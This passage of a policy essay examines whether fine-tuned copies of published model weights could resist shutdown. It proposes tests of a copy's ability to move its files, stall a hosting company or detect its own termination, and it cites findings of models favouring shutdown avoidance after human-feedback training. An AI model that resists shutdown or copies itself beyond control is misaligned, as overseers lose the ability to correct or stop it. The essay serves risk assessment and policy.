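The study did not measure corrigibility. Nobody ordered the altered model to stop, and the study left out self-improvement, the third kind of risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the threshold. The results still indicate how a worst-case shutdown test would probably turn out. Fine-tuning almost entirely removed the model's disposition to refuse dangerous requests but added little ability, such as knowing how to break into a network. Stopping when told to is also a disposition. If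 it behaves like refusal, a similar test would soon produce a model that resists shutdown, a result the developer could have assumed without running the test.

A developer would learn more by assuming that copy exists and testing how well it could stay running. The tests would measure whether it can move its files to another machine, stall a hosting company for a week, or notice that someone is about to end its process. These are abilities, so the method that Wallace and colleagues used for cybersecurity suits them. If the most dangerous copy that a well-funded team can make still fails all of these tests, an ordinary server control will stop it.

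A good result from such a test is provisional. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated their model for several reasons, including small training datasets and simple software around the model. People who download the weights have years to improve on these methods. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported tests with harmful fine-tuning before release.

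### Weights that withstand retraining

Nearly all the research on weights that resist fine-tuning concerns dangerous knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two approaches. One leaves the knowledge out of the pretraining text. In a 2025 study, filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning as methods applied after pretraining did. The other, unlearning, tries to remove the knowledge from a trained model. When outside testers attacked the best unlearning methods, the methods withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

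A step is one small adjustment of the weights. If each takes a second, 300 steps take five minutes, and a tenfold improvement in resistance adds 45 minutes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* similarly notes that even when a model withstands thousands of steps, an attack on it may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Such resistance might deter someone who is merely curious, but it is no obstacle to the attacker OpenAI imagined.

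Partial filtering may have even less effect. OpenAI cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such cut. This doesn't contradict the tenfold result, because OpenAI halved the data rather than removing it.

Filtering pretraining data works less well against resistance to shutdown than against dangerous knowledge. If a model has never read about a dangerous virus, an attacker must find the missing facts and teach them to it. Resisting an order takes no rare facts, and a model can learn the idea from any story about a stubborn employee. Tice and colleagues used a filter for discussion of AI and hostile machines such as HAL 9000 to remove 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and the resulting base model still chose the misaligned action 31% of the time. Even if a filter removed the idea entirely,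 a user could put it back with a paragraph in the prompt.

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit survived post-training and later fine-tuning on harmless data. This is encouraging for the model's default character, including in copies that people fine-tune for ordinary work. It isn't evidence that the weights would withstand someone trying to make the model resist correction, and the good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

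*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists ways to alter a model besides fine-tuning that a worst-case test has to cover, such as steering its internal activity, deleting parts of it, and merging it with other models. It adds that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which favours more research on such safeguards, calls them promising but early-stage. For now, a developer who publishes weights should assume that other people can change the model's character.

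### What does one more open model add?

That assumption doesn't settle whether publishing is wrong, because many open-weight models already exist. Kapoor and colleagues argue for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning how much they raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. In 2024 they found weak evidence of such an increase for several kinds of misuse, and they expected this assessment to change as models and defences changed.

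*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of a framework for assessing the risk that a release adds. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk, looks at existing defences, gives evidence of the added risk, asks how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the uncertainties. For shutdown, the threat might be a person who runs an agent that evades a hosting company's attempts to shut it down. That person can already train a character that resists shutdown from public weights, so releasing a new model of similar ability adds very little risk. A new model that plans much better than existing ones could add a lot, even if its default character is the most obedient yet published.

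OpenAI reasoned in this way about gpt-oss and found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of its biology tests. If anything, the comparison overstated the risk gpt-oss added, because the researchers fine-tuned only their own model and so understated what the others could do at their worst. They gave added risk more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

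Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that when each new model is compared only with existing ones, danger can keep rising through releases that are each only slightly more dangerous than the last. If every new model scores 3% higher on some measure of danger than the best open model before it, no single release looks important, but after twenty releases the score has risen by about 81%. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit, and for shutdown that limit should be on how well an altered copy can keep itself running.

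Publishing the weights also helps people who look for these problems. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that audits for tampering need full access to weights and internal states. Kane and colleagues could not have run their limited-parameter fine-tuning on a model they could reach only through a chat window. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) is a small example of work made possible by this access. Its experiments change an open model's internal activity to try to shift its answers from keeping a system running to stopping it, without affecting its other answers.

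The same paper cites a 2023 finding by Perez and colleagues that is a good reason to publish base weights in particular. The longer developers had trained models on human feedback, a common form of post-training, the more strongly the models' questionnaire answers favored avoiding shutdown. Post-training might therefore make a model's answers about shutdown worse, and an outsider needs both the base and finished versions of a current model to check this.

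But researchers don't need a public release to study the weights. A developer can bring testers to its own premises or give a few of them a copy under contract. These arrangements work fairly well for audits of a single model, but they help less for a student with an unusual idea or a researcher whose findings the developer wouldn't welcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can also study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

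### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's guidance for developers includes parts of both standards. The European Commission describes *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a voluntary tool that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Code's safety rules, in the *Safety & Security Chapter* (republished by the Future of Life Institute), apply only to the most advanced models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk.

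The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control, which it defines as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition covers more than the model's character, since people can also lose that ability when nobody knows where copies of the model are.

The *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to test the model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and it sets two minimum conditions for eliciting them. First, testers must match the elicitation skills of the misusers in the scenario they are studying, which resembles the worst-elicitable-character standard with a realistic attacker's budget. Second, they must test the model in a setup that matches how people are expected to use it, including its tools, which is closer to the default-character standard.

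The chapter doesn't specify the misuser's budget. It does define one kind of attacker for protecting unpublished weights from theft, a team of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. A developer could use that definition in its elicitation tests. The €1 million limit is close to the lower end of what OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

The chapter does not forbid publishing weights, but it requires safety measures to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. One measure it suggests is withholding the weights at first. A filter on the developer's server can help a hosted model meet this requirement, but not a published one, because anyone with a copy can run it without the filter. If the finished model falls under these rules, its base weights probably do too, since the chapter generally counts versions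 with few or no safety measures as part of the model.

Some of the Code's provisions use the same reasoning as Kapoor and colleagues. A company needn't protect a model's weights against theft if a more capable model is already public. It can also skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on the relevant tests, and the reference must either predate the Code or have gone through the full assessment. These conditions make it harder for a series of small increases to pass unexamined than a loose comparison with the latest open model would.

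The Code's requirements for the period after release are the ones that fit published weights least well. If a model's risks turn out to be unacceptable, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. A company can do this with a hosted assistant, but it can't recall copies of published weights. It can still stop offering the file and change the licence for later versions. When deciding whether to publish, the company therefore has to allow for whatever people may later learn to do with the model. The Code provides for this in part by requiring a safety margin that accounts for later gains in capability, weak elicitation and bypassed safeguards.

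Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that free, open-source models are exempt from the Code's documentation duties if they pose no systemic risk. Developers of advanced open models must still meet those duties.

The Code covers only the companies that sign it. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, all of which have published weights. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which make the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models, are not on the list, though the Commission says some signatories may take time to appear. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to show their compliance in another way.
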